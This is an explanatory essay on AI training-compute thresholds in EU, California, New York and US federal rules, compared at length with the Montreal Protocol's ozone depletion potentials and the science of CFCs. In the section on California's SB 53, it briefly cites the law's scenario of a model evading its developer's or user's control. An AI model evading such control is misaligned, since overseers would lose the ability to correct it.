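# Training compute without a causal model of harm: a comparison with ozone depletion potentials

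## What do regulators count when they count training compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal parts. Since 2023, governments have used training compute to pick out the most advanced models for regulation. Developers whose models take more than a set number of operations to train have duties that other developers do not. Lawmakers adopted the count because they worry that very capable models might cause, or help people cause, harms as severe as mass death or a lasting loss of human control, but the count does not measure those dangers.

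### From chips to FLOP

The arithmetic is short. Take the speed of a chip in operations per second, then multiply by the number of chips and by the seconds they run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defence of the metric in the policy literature, give the case of a single NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI data centres. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week it gets through 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Large training runs use thousands of such chips. For 10,000 of them running for 90 days, the sum is:

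10,000 chips × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 7.78 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That total is a maximum, because real chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If these chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed (a figure chosen for illustration), the total would drop to 9.7 × 10^24, just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The same cluster at the same efficiency would have to run for about two and a half years to reach 10^26, the number in American state law.

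A developer can also estimate the total from the design of the model. For the usual kind of language model, the rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Developers know both numbers before training starts, so a regulator can ask about a planned run.

Training compute is the total amount of computation used to train a model, though people often confuse it with the power of a computer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. Chip performance, in FLOP per second, would then be the car's speed. A slow cluster can therefore pass any threshold if it runs for long enough.

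There is no agreed standard for what counts as training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest run, in which the model learns from a broad mass of data. They argue that the fitted curves relating compute to performance describe pre-training, and that later adjustments usually add only about 1 percent, or 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. (Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, so 14 percent amounts to about five weeks of growth.) Lawmakers count more than pre-training. The EU includes everything the developer does to enhance the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and California and New York include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 1 percent figure dates from 2024 and may not hold for models that get much of their training from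 reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training, even when they add little compute, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

### Why count a proxy?

Regulators can't directly measure the expected harm of a model, especially one that nobody has trained yet, so they count training compute as a proxy. Heim and Koessler make a good case for compute, based mostly on convenience. Compute is easy to calculate and available early, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design or training data. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. They estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, assuming a rental price that they call optimistic. A developer who uses less compute to avoid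 regulation gets a worse model, at least with the same algorithms. Tests of what a model can do are more closely related to harm, but they need a model to test, and a developer may be able to lower a score on one benchmark without making the model much less capable.

None of these features supplies a causal harm model, which is a numerical account of how a change in the counted quantity changes the expected harm. If C is a model's training compute, H(C) is the harm one should expect from it. A regulator who had H could calculate how much more harm a threshold of 10^25 would prevent than a threshold of 10^26. It could tell whether a model with four times the compute is four times as dangerous, slightly more dangerous, or no different. It would also know that limiting C *causes* the harm to fall, which is a stronger claim than that the two have tended to rise together. A regulator without H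 may still have good reason to think that bigger models are more dangerous on the whole, but it can't calculate how much more dangerous they are.

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, adopted in September 1987 and in force since January 1989, limits the production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and of halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. Later amendments added more chemicals. Because these substances differ in how much ozone they destroy, the treaty gives each one an ozone depletion potential (ODP), which is the ozone that a kilogram of it destroys divided by the ozone that a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys. A country multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by the ODP, adds up the results within a group of chemicals, and has to keep the sum under its limit. The first version required industrial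 countries to freeze CFC consumption at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s, and later revisions cut it to almost nothing. No measure in AI regulation has an empirical basis comparable to that of the ODP, which is based on measured atmospheric chemistry.

### Trigger, cap and tradeable quota

How much that matters depends on what the regulator does with the count.

A trigger is a threshold above which duties such as notification or testing begin, though the activity stays legal. To justify one, a regulator needs to believe that models above the threshold deserve a closer look more often than models below it, and that the closer look is worth the effort. If the threshold is badly placed, some harmless models go through needless tests and some dangerous ones escape testing. The tests can correct the first error by showing that those models are harmless.

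Several proposals for an international AI treaty include caps on training compute, which forbid training above a threshold. A cap needs much more justification than a threshold that only triggers testing, because society loses whatever good the forbidden models would have done and no later test can recover it. The level of a cap therefore has to reflect some judgement about how much harm models above it would do.

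A tradeable quota is a limited allowance, in a common unit, that holders can exchange between activities or actors. The Montreal Protocol allows such exchanges even within one country. Because the treaty rates CFC-113 at 0.8, a country can give up one tonne of CFC-11 and use 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113 instead. This leaves total ozone depletion roughly unchanged only if 0.8 is about right. Similarly, trading a quota in FLOP would leave total expected harm unchanged only if every operation added the same expected harm, whoever performed it and in whatever training run. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP would then be as dangerous as one of 10^26, leaving aside any fixed risk per model. Hardly anyone seems to believe this, and a threshold that applies to each model separately makes sense only if it is false.

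### The thresholds in law

The compute thresholds enacted so far trigger obligations for developers. The first was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (its learned numbers) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* records. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, also used compute to define the models it covered, but the governor vetoed it.

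The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, left the threshold unchanged, according to the consolidated text of that date in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Providers of such models must notify the European Commission. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists their other duties: evaluating the model, adversarially testing it, assessing and mitigating risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against theft and misuse. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to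 fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

A provider whose model is above 10^25 may contest the European presumption of systemic risk by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses none. Technology's Legal Edge describes this route in the Commission's guidelines. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria of Annex XIII. In the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, training compute is one of several criteria, along with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

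The Commission can change the threshold by itself, through a delegated act, and has been under pressure to do so. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass 10^25 and the Commission had still not committed to an update.

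California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who trains one must publish a transparency report when deploying it and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of the models.

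SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The statute doesn't explain how its training compute threshold of 10^26 operations relates to these harms. Instead, it requires large developers to define the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and assess their models for them. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may also come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and may then need further legislation.

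From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, and National Law Review expects the law's scope to change as a result. The stated aim is to keep "frontier model" applying to models at the frontier. The department must consider how simple the test is, how early a developer can apply it and whether outsiders can verify it, but the listed criteria do not include a fixed level of danger.

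New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The rewrite changed the act's scope (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Its 10^26 threshold, $500 million revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk all match California's (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*), but developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence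 in form, but the statement must list only owners, addresses and contact persons, and developers don't have to include proof of safety. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Congress may yet add a federal version. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its sponsors are rewriting it so that more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill had not passed by 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described the states as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation.

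### The chain from compute to risk

The recital explaining the EU's threshold (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds but make a much weaker claim, that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk.

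Loss is the error in a model's predictions, for instance of the next word in a text, and it falls fairly smoothly as compute rises. Capabilities are the tasks the model can do. They tend to improve as loss falls, but some seem to emerge suddenly, and on a few tasks performance has worsened for a time as models grew. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and are able to, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack or a failure. None of the three correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "only … a very crude proxy" for risk. They would use compute as a first filter, then use evaluations of the model to decide which safeguards its developer must adopt.

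They give no numbers for the chain. As an illustration, suppose each of its three links had a correlation of 0.8, which is high, and each quantity depended linearly on the one before it and otherwise only on chance. Compute and risk would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and differences in compute would account for about a quarter of the variation in risk. That might be enough to decide which models to examine first, but it would not give a regulator H(C), because a correlation describes the models developers have built so far, and a cap or quota would change which ones they build.

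## How is an ozone depletion potential worked out, and what in it is measured?

Scientists have measured many of the physical and chemical steps that lead from the counted quantity of an ozone-depleting chemical to the harm it causes. An ozone depletion potential (ODP) summarizes those steps in one number per chemical. How far a regulator can trust that number depends on which parts come from a laboratory, which from air samples, and which from a computer model of the atmosphere.

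### From the spray can to the ozone layer

A molecule of CFC-11 (CCl₃F) has one carbon atom, three chlorine atoms and one fluorine atom. Very little can destroy it in the troposphere, the lowest 10 to 15 kilometres of the atmosphere. Rain doesn't wash it out, and it doesn't react with hydroxyl (OH), the short-lived molecule that removes many other gases. Energetic ultraviolet light can break it up, but the ozone and oxygen higher up absorb nearly all of that light. Winds therefore have time to spread the molecule round the world, and after a year or two its location hardly depends on where it was released.

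Air rises slowly from the tropics into the stratosphere, the next layer up, which holds most of the ozone. Velders and Daniel (2014), in *Uncertainty analysis of projections of ozone-depleting substances*, take air in the lower stratosphere of the middle latitudes to have been there for about three years on average, and air over Antarctica in spring for about five and a half. At these heights the ultraviolet light is strong enough to split the CFC:

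CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

The fragment soon loses its other two chlorine atoms. Each free chlorine atom can then attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net result: O₃ + O → 2 O₂

The cycle leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can react again, and one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before air currents carry it back down. But the chlorine spends much of that time in compounds that don't attack ozone. Chlorine atoms react with methane to form hydrogen chloride (HCl), and ClO reacts with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). At any moment, these two compounds hold most of the free chlorine in the lower stratosphere.

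Antarctica is different because its winter is cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the cloud particles the two inactive gases react with each other and give off chlorine gas (Cl₂), which the returning sun splits into atoms in spring. Free oxygen atoms are scarce there, so the second step of the ordinary cycle is slow. But ClO is now so abundant that its molecules combine in pairs:

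ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2 Cl + O₂

2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

Net result: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂

This cycle does much of the damage in the ozone hole.

Bromine, which comes from halons among other sources, destroys far more ozone per atom than chlorine does. Bromine atoms barely react with methane, and sunlight quickly breaks up bromine nitrate, so a much larger share of the bromine is free to attack ozone at any time. Bromine also destroys ozone in combination with chlorine, through the reaction BrO + ClO → Br + Cl + O₂, which frees both atoms without needing a loose oxygen atom. This reaction can therefore run in the lower stratosphere, where ozone is most plentiful. Velders and Daniel count one bromine atom as equal to 60 chlorine atoms in the middle latitudes and 65 over Antarctica in spring. Because part of bromine's effect requires chlorine, this factor depends on the state of the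 atmosphere.

### Two ways to get the number

The atmospheric scientist Donald Wuebbles proposed the ODP in 1983 as the result of a model calculation. Modellers simulate steady emissions of a gas until ozone stops falling. They divide the global average loss in the ozone column (all the ozone above a point on the ground) by the kilograms of gas emitted per year. Then they do the same for CFC-11. The ODP is the first result divided by the second.

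Dreyfus, Montzka and colleagues point out in *A method for calculating offsets to ozone depletion and climate impacts* that that ratio also gives the cumulative ozone loss from a single release, relative to CFC-11. A steady emission can be treated as a series of equal yearly releases. Once the atmosphere reaches a steady state, each year's ozone loss includes the first-year effect of this year's release, the second-year effect of last year's, and so on, which adds up to the lifetime effect of one release. The sum has no cut-off date. CFC-115 has a lifetime of 540 years, so much of the ozone loss counted in its ODP will happen centuries from now.

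Because an ODP is a ratio, a model error that inflates the ozone loss from every gas by the same proportion cancels out. But an ODP doesn't give the amount of ozone that a kilogram of a gas destroys, so scientists still need a calculation in absolute terms to predict how much ozone a given limit will save.

In 1992 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed a shortcut that replaces most of the model with observed quantities. In the form that Velders and Daniel use, it is:

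ODP = (chlorine atoms + α × bromine atoms) / 3 × (f / f₁₁) × (τ / τ₁₁) × (M₁₁ / M)

The subscript 11 marks the values for CFC-11. The first term is the number of chlorine and bromine atoms in a molecule, with bromine multiplied by its factor α (alpha), divided by the three chlorine atoms in CFC-11. The release fraction, f, is the share of the gas that has broken up and freed its chlorine or bromine in stratospheric air of a given age, usually three years. The lifetime, τ, is the average time a molecule survives in the atmosphere. A gas that lasts twice as long builds up to twice the concentration for the same emissions. The gas's molar mass, M, is in the denominator because a kilogram of a lighter gas contains more molecules.

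### HCFC-22 worked through

HCFC-22 (CHClF₂) is a common refrigerant in air conditioners. It is one of the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry adopted as temporary substitutes for CFCs. Hydroxyl radicals (OH) react with its hydrogen atom, breaking down most of the HCFC-22 before it reaches the stratosphere.

| Input | HCFC-22 | CFC-11 | Factor in the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
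| Chlorine atoms | 1 | 3 | 0.333 |
| Release fraction | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.277 |
| Lifetime (years) | 12 | 52 | 0.231 |
| Molar mass (grams per mole) | 86.5 | 137.4 | 1.59 |

The four factors multiply to 0.034, so a kilogram of HCFC-22 destroys about 3.4 percent as much ozone as a kilogram of CFC-11. Velders and Daniel report the same value. The treaty's figure is 0.055, about 60 percent higher.

The atom count and the molar mass follow from the chemical formula, and nobody disputes them. The other inputs are harder to get.

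The lifetime of HCFC-22 combines laboratory work with long-term monitoring and some modelling. Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2022), in *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs*, list the values in the latest complete ozone assessment from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Reaction with OH in the troposphere would by itself give HCFC-22 a lifetime of 13 years, losses in the stratosphere 120 years, and uptake by the ocean 1,174 years. The rates of loss add up:

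1/13 + 1/120 + 1/1,174 ≈ 1/11.6

The total is thus 11.6 years. It depends almost entirely on the 13-year figure, which chemists can't get from the laboratory alone. They can measure how fast OH reacts with HCFC-22 in a flask, but they also need to know how much OH the whole troposphere contains, and OH is too scarce and short-lived to survey directly. They infer the amount from methyl chloroform, a solvent whose concentration two monitoring networks have tracked around the world. Those records imply that methyl chloroform has a lifetime of 5.0 years. Burkholder and colleagues remove the losses to the stratosphere and the ocean, which leaves 6.1 years for the reaction with OH. They then calculate the lifetime of HCFC-22 from how much more slowly it reacts with OH than methyl chloroform does.

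Models matter more for CFC-11, which breaks up almost entirely in the stratosphere. Laboratories measure how strongly the molecule absorbs each wavelength of ultraviolet light, but its lifetime also depends on how fast air carries it up to where that light is strong. Nobody can directly observe a lifetime in the stratosphere, so an international review in 2013 combined atmospheric models with observations and laboratory data. It raised the best estimate for CFC-11 from 45 to 52 years. Because ODPs are defined relative to CFC-11, this revision lowered the ODPs of most other gases.

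Scientists calculate release fractions from samples of stratospheric air, which they collect with aircraft and balloons. They compare how much of the gas remains in a sample with how much there was when the air entered the stratosphere. In air about three years old, 47 of every 100 CFC-11 molecules have broken up, but only 13 of every 100 HCFC-22 molecules. The scientists have to estimate the age of the air from other gases, then look up the concentration when the air entered the stratosphere. If the concentration was rising quickly, a small error in the age causes a large error in the release fraction. Velders and Daniel report that this made the early measurements for two other HCFCs unreliable. Newer measurements by Johannes Laube and colleagues in 2013 gave release fractions about 20 percent lower overall. For most gases, the ratios to CFC-11 changed less than the fractions themselves,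 but this was not true of the HCFCs. The newer measurements would lower the ODP of HCFC-22 from 0.034 to 0.024.

The bromine factor comes from models that use reaction rates from the laboratory. It doesn't affect HCFC-22, which has no bromine, but it dominates the result for the halons. Halon-1301 has one bromine atom, so the first term of the formula is 60/3, or 20, and the ODP is 15.2.

Each WMO assessment updates the inputs. The fact sheet *ODP values* (2016) lists HCFC-22 at 0.05 in the assessments of 1998, 2002 and 2006, 0.04 in 2010 and 0.034 in 2014. Burkholder and colleagues record a rise to 0.038 in 2022. The change in lifetime from 12 to 11.6 years can't explain the rise, since it would have lowered the result slightly, to 0.033. For the formula to give 0.038, the release fraction of HCFC-22 would have to be 0.32 of CFC-11's, compared with 0.28 in the example. The next full assessment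 is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

### How uncertain is it?

Velders and Daniel knew of no earlier full uncertainty analysis for ODPs. They took the error in each input and combined them in the standard way for a product of independent quantities, which is to add the squares of the percentage errors and take the square root. For HCFC-22 the errors (one standard deviation) are 20 percent for its release fraction, 10 percent for CFC-11's, 16 percent for its lifetime and 22 percent for CFC-11's:

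√(20² + 10² + 16² + 22²) ≈ 35 percent

The 95 percent range is about twice as wide, plus or minus 69 percent, which puts the ODP of HCFC-22 between roughly 0.011 and 0.057. The treaty's value of 0.055 is just inside this range. The 22 percent uncertainty in CFC-11's lifetime is probably too large, since it covers the full spread between different methods of estimating that lifetime. An uncertainty of 11 percent, which is probably too small, narrows the ODP range to plus or minus 58 percent and leaves 0.055 just outside. With the 22 percent figure, almost half of the variance in HCFC-22's ODP comes from CFC-11.

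The ranges are narrower for CFCs, at 30 to 37 percent, and wider for gases that contain bromine, mostly between 60 and 90 percent. The bromine ranges are wider partly because the bromine factor is itself uncertain by 25 percent (one standard deviation). These errors are large for a number that the treaty gives to two significant figures, but their size is known, and researchers can say which measurement would reduce them.

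| Gas | Treaty | Velders and Daniel (95 percent range) | Burkholder and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 0.73 (± 34%) | 0.75 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 0.81 (± 34%) | 0.82 |
| CFC-114 | 1.0 | 0.50 (± 37%) | 0.53 |
| CFC-115 | 0.6 | 0.26 (± 34%) | 0.45 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 0.034 (± 69%) | 0.038 |
| HCFC-141b | 0.11 | 0.102 (± 68%) | 0.102 |
| HCFC-142b | 0.065 | 0.057 (± 67%) | 0.057 |

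CFC-115 has the least settled ODP in the table, and newer observations have changed it again. Tuffnell, Leedham-Elvidge and colleagues (2026), in *Observationally-derived Fractional Release Factors, Ozone Depletion Potentials, and Stratospheric Lifetimes*, studied four long-lived CFCs and put CFC-115 at 0.28. Their value for CFC-114, 0.52, is almost exactly the 2022 value, but the ODP of CFC-13 rose from 0.3 to 0.44 and that of CFC-114a fell from 0.72 to 0.54. They found a release fraction of only 0.06 for CFC-115, so an error of 0.02 would change its ODP by a third. The three gases whose ODPs changed have little effect on ozone because they are rare. CFC-115, the most common of them, makes up fewer than 9 molecules in every trillion molecules of air, compared with almost 500 for CFC-12.

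### Tonnes times ODP

Because the treaty limits the ODP-weighted total for a group, countries can choose which of its gases to cut. Suppose a country uses 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and 200 tonnes of HCFC-141b, which manufacturers used to make foam. Its total is:

1,000 × 0.055 + 200 × 0.11 = 77 ODP-tonnes

If the country's limit falls to 55, it can give up all of its HCFC-141b or 400 tonnes of its HCFC-22. The two cuts count equally under the law, but with the 2022 values, the first avoids the equivalent of 20.4 tonnes of CFC-11 and the second 15.2. The cheaper choice for the country might therefore protect a quarter less ozone. Among the CFCs in the table, CFC-114 has the largest mismatch between its legal value and its 2022 value. A country that replaced it with the same weight of CFC-11 would have stayed within its limit and roughly doubled the damage.

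When a country exchanges one HCFC for another, the uncertainty in the exchange differs from the uncertainty in either gas's ODP. The values for CFC-11 cancel out, and most of the errors in the two lifetimes also cancel because OH destroys both gases. The errors in the release fractions remain. If those errors are independent, the figures in Velders and Daniel imply an uncertainty of almost 60 percent in the ratio between the ODPs of HCFC-22 and HCFC-141b. The treaty doesn't allow swaps between groups, so no country could make up for extra halons by cutting CFCs. Whatever the negotiators' reasons for this rule, it prevents exchanges that would depend on the uncertain bromine factor.

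Swapping gases by ODP also requires ozone loss to rise in proportion to emissions. Dreyfus and colleagues cite three modelling studies which found that it very nearly does for long-lived gases, both worldwide and over Antarctica, as long as other conditions, such as the amount of fine particles in the stratosphere, stay the same. A swap between CFC-11 (lifetime 52 years) and CFC-115 (540 years) may leave total ozone loss unchanged, but it moves much of that loss to another century. Dreyfus and colleagues accept this when they propose that countries offset illegal production by destroying old stocks, a method that matches cumulative damage but not the damage in each year.

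The treaty counts the amounts of chemicals that countries produce and consume, while an ODP applies to the amount that reaches the air. For spray cans, the two amounts are nearly the same. But rigid foam and refrigerators can hold their gas for decades. Velders and Daniel use estimates that equipment and products worldwide still contained about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 1.6 million tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2008. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Dreyfus and colleagues write that governments at first expected leaks from this use to be trivial but now know they can be significant.

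Scientists use the same weighting to add up emissions across all groups. Velders and Daniel estimate that human emissions peaked around 1988 at the equivalent of 1.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 a year, with a range of 0.9 to 1.8 million.

### Where the ODP stops working

One ODP per gas is enough only if the gas lasts long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere. Some chlorine and bromine compounds last less than about half a year, such as bromoform, which sunlight breaks up in around 23 days. If such a gas is released beneath a tropical storm, the rising air can carry much of it to the stratosphere before it breaks up. The same amount released from a northern city in winter will mostly break up lower down, where rain removes the products. The ODP of a short-lived gas therefore varies with the place and season of emission, and Burkholder and colleagues warn that their values for these gases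 are only representative and probably don't hold everywhere.

Nitrous oxide (N₂O), which people release mainly by fertilising soil, has no chlorine or bromine, so the shortcut formula gives it an ODP of zero. But it does destroy ozone, because some of it turns into nitric oxide in the stratosphere, which drives a catalytic cycle much like chlorine's. In 2009 A. R. Ravishankara and colleagues used an atmospheric model to calculate an ODP of 0.017, which Burkholder and colleagues still list. That is less than half the figure for HCFC-22, but people emit so much nitrous oxide that by 2009 it had become the largest ozone-depleting emission when weighted by ODP. The Montreal Protocol doesn't limit it. Nitrous oxide's ODP also depends on the other gases in the air, because nitrogen dioxide binds ClO as chlorine nitrate. Adding nitrous oxide to a stratosphere that contains a lot of chlorine therefore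 protects some ozone from the chlorine while destroying other ozone directly.

The ODP also leaves out every harm other than ozone loss, even when the same molecule causes it. CFC-11 and CFC-12 both have a value of 1.0 in the treaty, but by Burkholder and colleagues' figures, a kilogram of CFC-12 warms the climate about twice as much over a hundred years. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses, contain no chlorine and don't deplete ozone themselves. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that they are strong greenhouse gases. A country could have brought its ODP-weighted total to zero by switching to them entirely, so governments had to limit HFCs separately in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which weights them by their effect on the climate.

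Even for ozone, the calculation stops at the change in the ozone column. It doesn't estimate how much more ultraviolet light reaches the ground or how many people become ill as a result. The number of illnesses also depends on where people live, how they behave and what medical care they get. Dreyfus and colleagues know of no simple unit, comparable to the ODP, for these health effects.

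## How sure was the link from CFCs to human harm when the treaty was signed?

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists understood how CFCs could destroy ozone but were much less sure how much ozone would be lost, or how many people would fall ill as a result. Long records from outside Antarctica showed no clear loss of ozone. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica, though the proof came over the next six months.

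Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the arguments for controls had rested on "unproven scientific theories", and the record of forecasts before the treaty mostly supports him. Many accounts written after the treaty tell a simpler story. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) presents the treaty as the world's response to a problem discovered in 1985, and in IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* the discovery of the ozone hole spurs governments to act.

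### A decade of changing forecasts

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone proposed that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone for decades, but they knew of little chlorine there. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as a large source. According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), Molina and Rowland predicted that rising levels of CFCs could destroy 7 to 13 percent of stratospheric ozone over the next hundred years.

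The US National Academy of Sciences then made four estimates in eight years. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports the first two, and *Ozone less endangered* (The Christian Science Monitor) reports the others.

| Academy report | Forecast of ozone loss from CFCs |
| --- | --- |
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The 1976 report supported Molina and Rowland's hypothesis but advised the government to delay regulation, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The United States still banned CFCs in spray cans two years later. The 1979 report predicted that half of the loss would occur within 30 years. At about the same time, as Jacobs notes, a British government report called the significance of such estimates doubtful because scientists understood ozone depletion too poorly.

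Most of the swings came from laboratory work. Cicerone, in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to the 1982 report, explains that chemists kept remeasuring reaction rates and finding compounds that the models had left out. Between 1979 and 1981, for example, they found that hydroxyl (OH) reacts faster with nitric acid than they had thought. Models with the new rate had less OH in the lower stratosphere. Because OH frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, they also had less active chlorine and predicted less ozone loss. This and several similar changes lowered the forecast to about 6 percent. Cicerone expected more swings because most of the revised rates were still very uncertain and nobody had yet detected chlorine nitrate in the atmosphere, where it is one of the main stores of inactive chlorine.

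He was much more confident about the mechanism. Field measurements had supported every element of the original hypothesis, and he saw no serious doubt that chlorine would strongly attack ozone at about 40 kilometres. His doubts concerned the air below 30 kilometres, where the chemistry was less certain and winds mattered more. As ozone thinned higher up, extra ozone might form lower down, and the total above any point on the ground might hardly change.

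Measurements of ozone couldn't settle the matter either. A 1981 industry assessment in the archive of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) lists three statistical analyses of ozone from 1970 to 1979, all of which found increases too small to distinguish from zero. Five years later, a research panel of the Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated a loss of 0.26 percent per decade for 1970 to 1984, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 1.2 percent to a gain of 0.7 percent. Industry had an interest in finding no loss, but university statisticians did this analysis, and Benedick agrees that measurements had shown no significant loss over the middle latitudes. A real loss may also have been partly hidden. Cicerone cites a calculation that exhaust from jet aircraft had created enough ozone in the lower atmosphere during the 1970s to mask a 1.5 percent loss higher up.

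### A hole that the models had missed

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that spring ozone over Halley Bay was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues point out in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* that Shigeru Chubachi had reported unusually low values from a Japanese Antarctic station the year before. No model had predicted anything like this. The Academy's latest forecast was a loss of 2 to 4 percent, far in the future. The models behind it included only reactions between gases, so they missed the reactions on cloud particles that release chlorine in the Antarctic spring.

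Farman's team correctly suspected CFCs, but the forecasts had missed the 40 percent loss, so they were weak evidence for what caused it. Benedick says that during the negotiations most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly, because it didn't fit the models and might have had natural causes. In April 1987 UNEP brought seven scientists to Würzburg to compare models for the negotiators. The summary in UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987) doesn't mention Antarctica, which is consistent with Benedick's account. It does warn that "unexpected and unexplained changes to the atmosphere may occur", and suggests that the treaty might need a way to respond to them quickly.

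The dates also make it hard to call the treaty a response to proof. An alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before formal talks began. By 1 May 1987, delegates had agreed in principle to freeze CFCs in 1990 and cut them by 20 percent by 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). During the final talks in Montreal that September, research aircraft were still flying into the ozone hole to measure its chemistry. The first results, released about two weeks after the signing, showed high levels of chlorine and the largest seasonal drop in Antarctic ozone yet recorded. The full papers followed in 1989.

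In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, published its review of all the ozone measurements. It found that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and halons were responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty had been signed six months earlier but had not yet entered into force.

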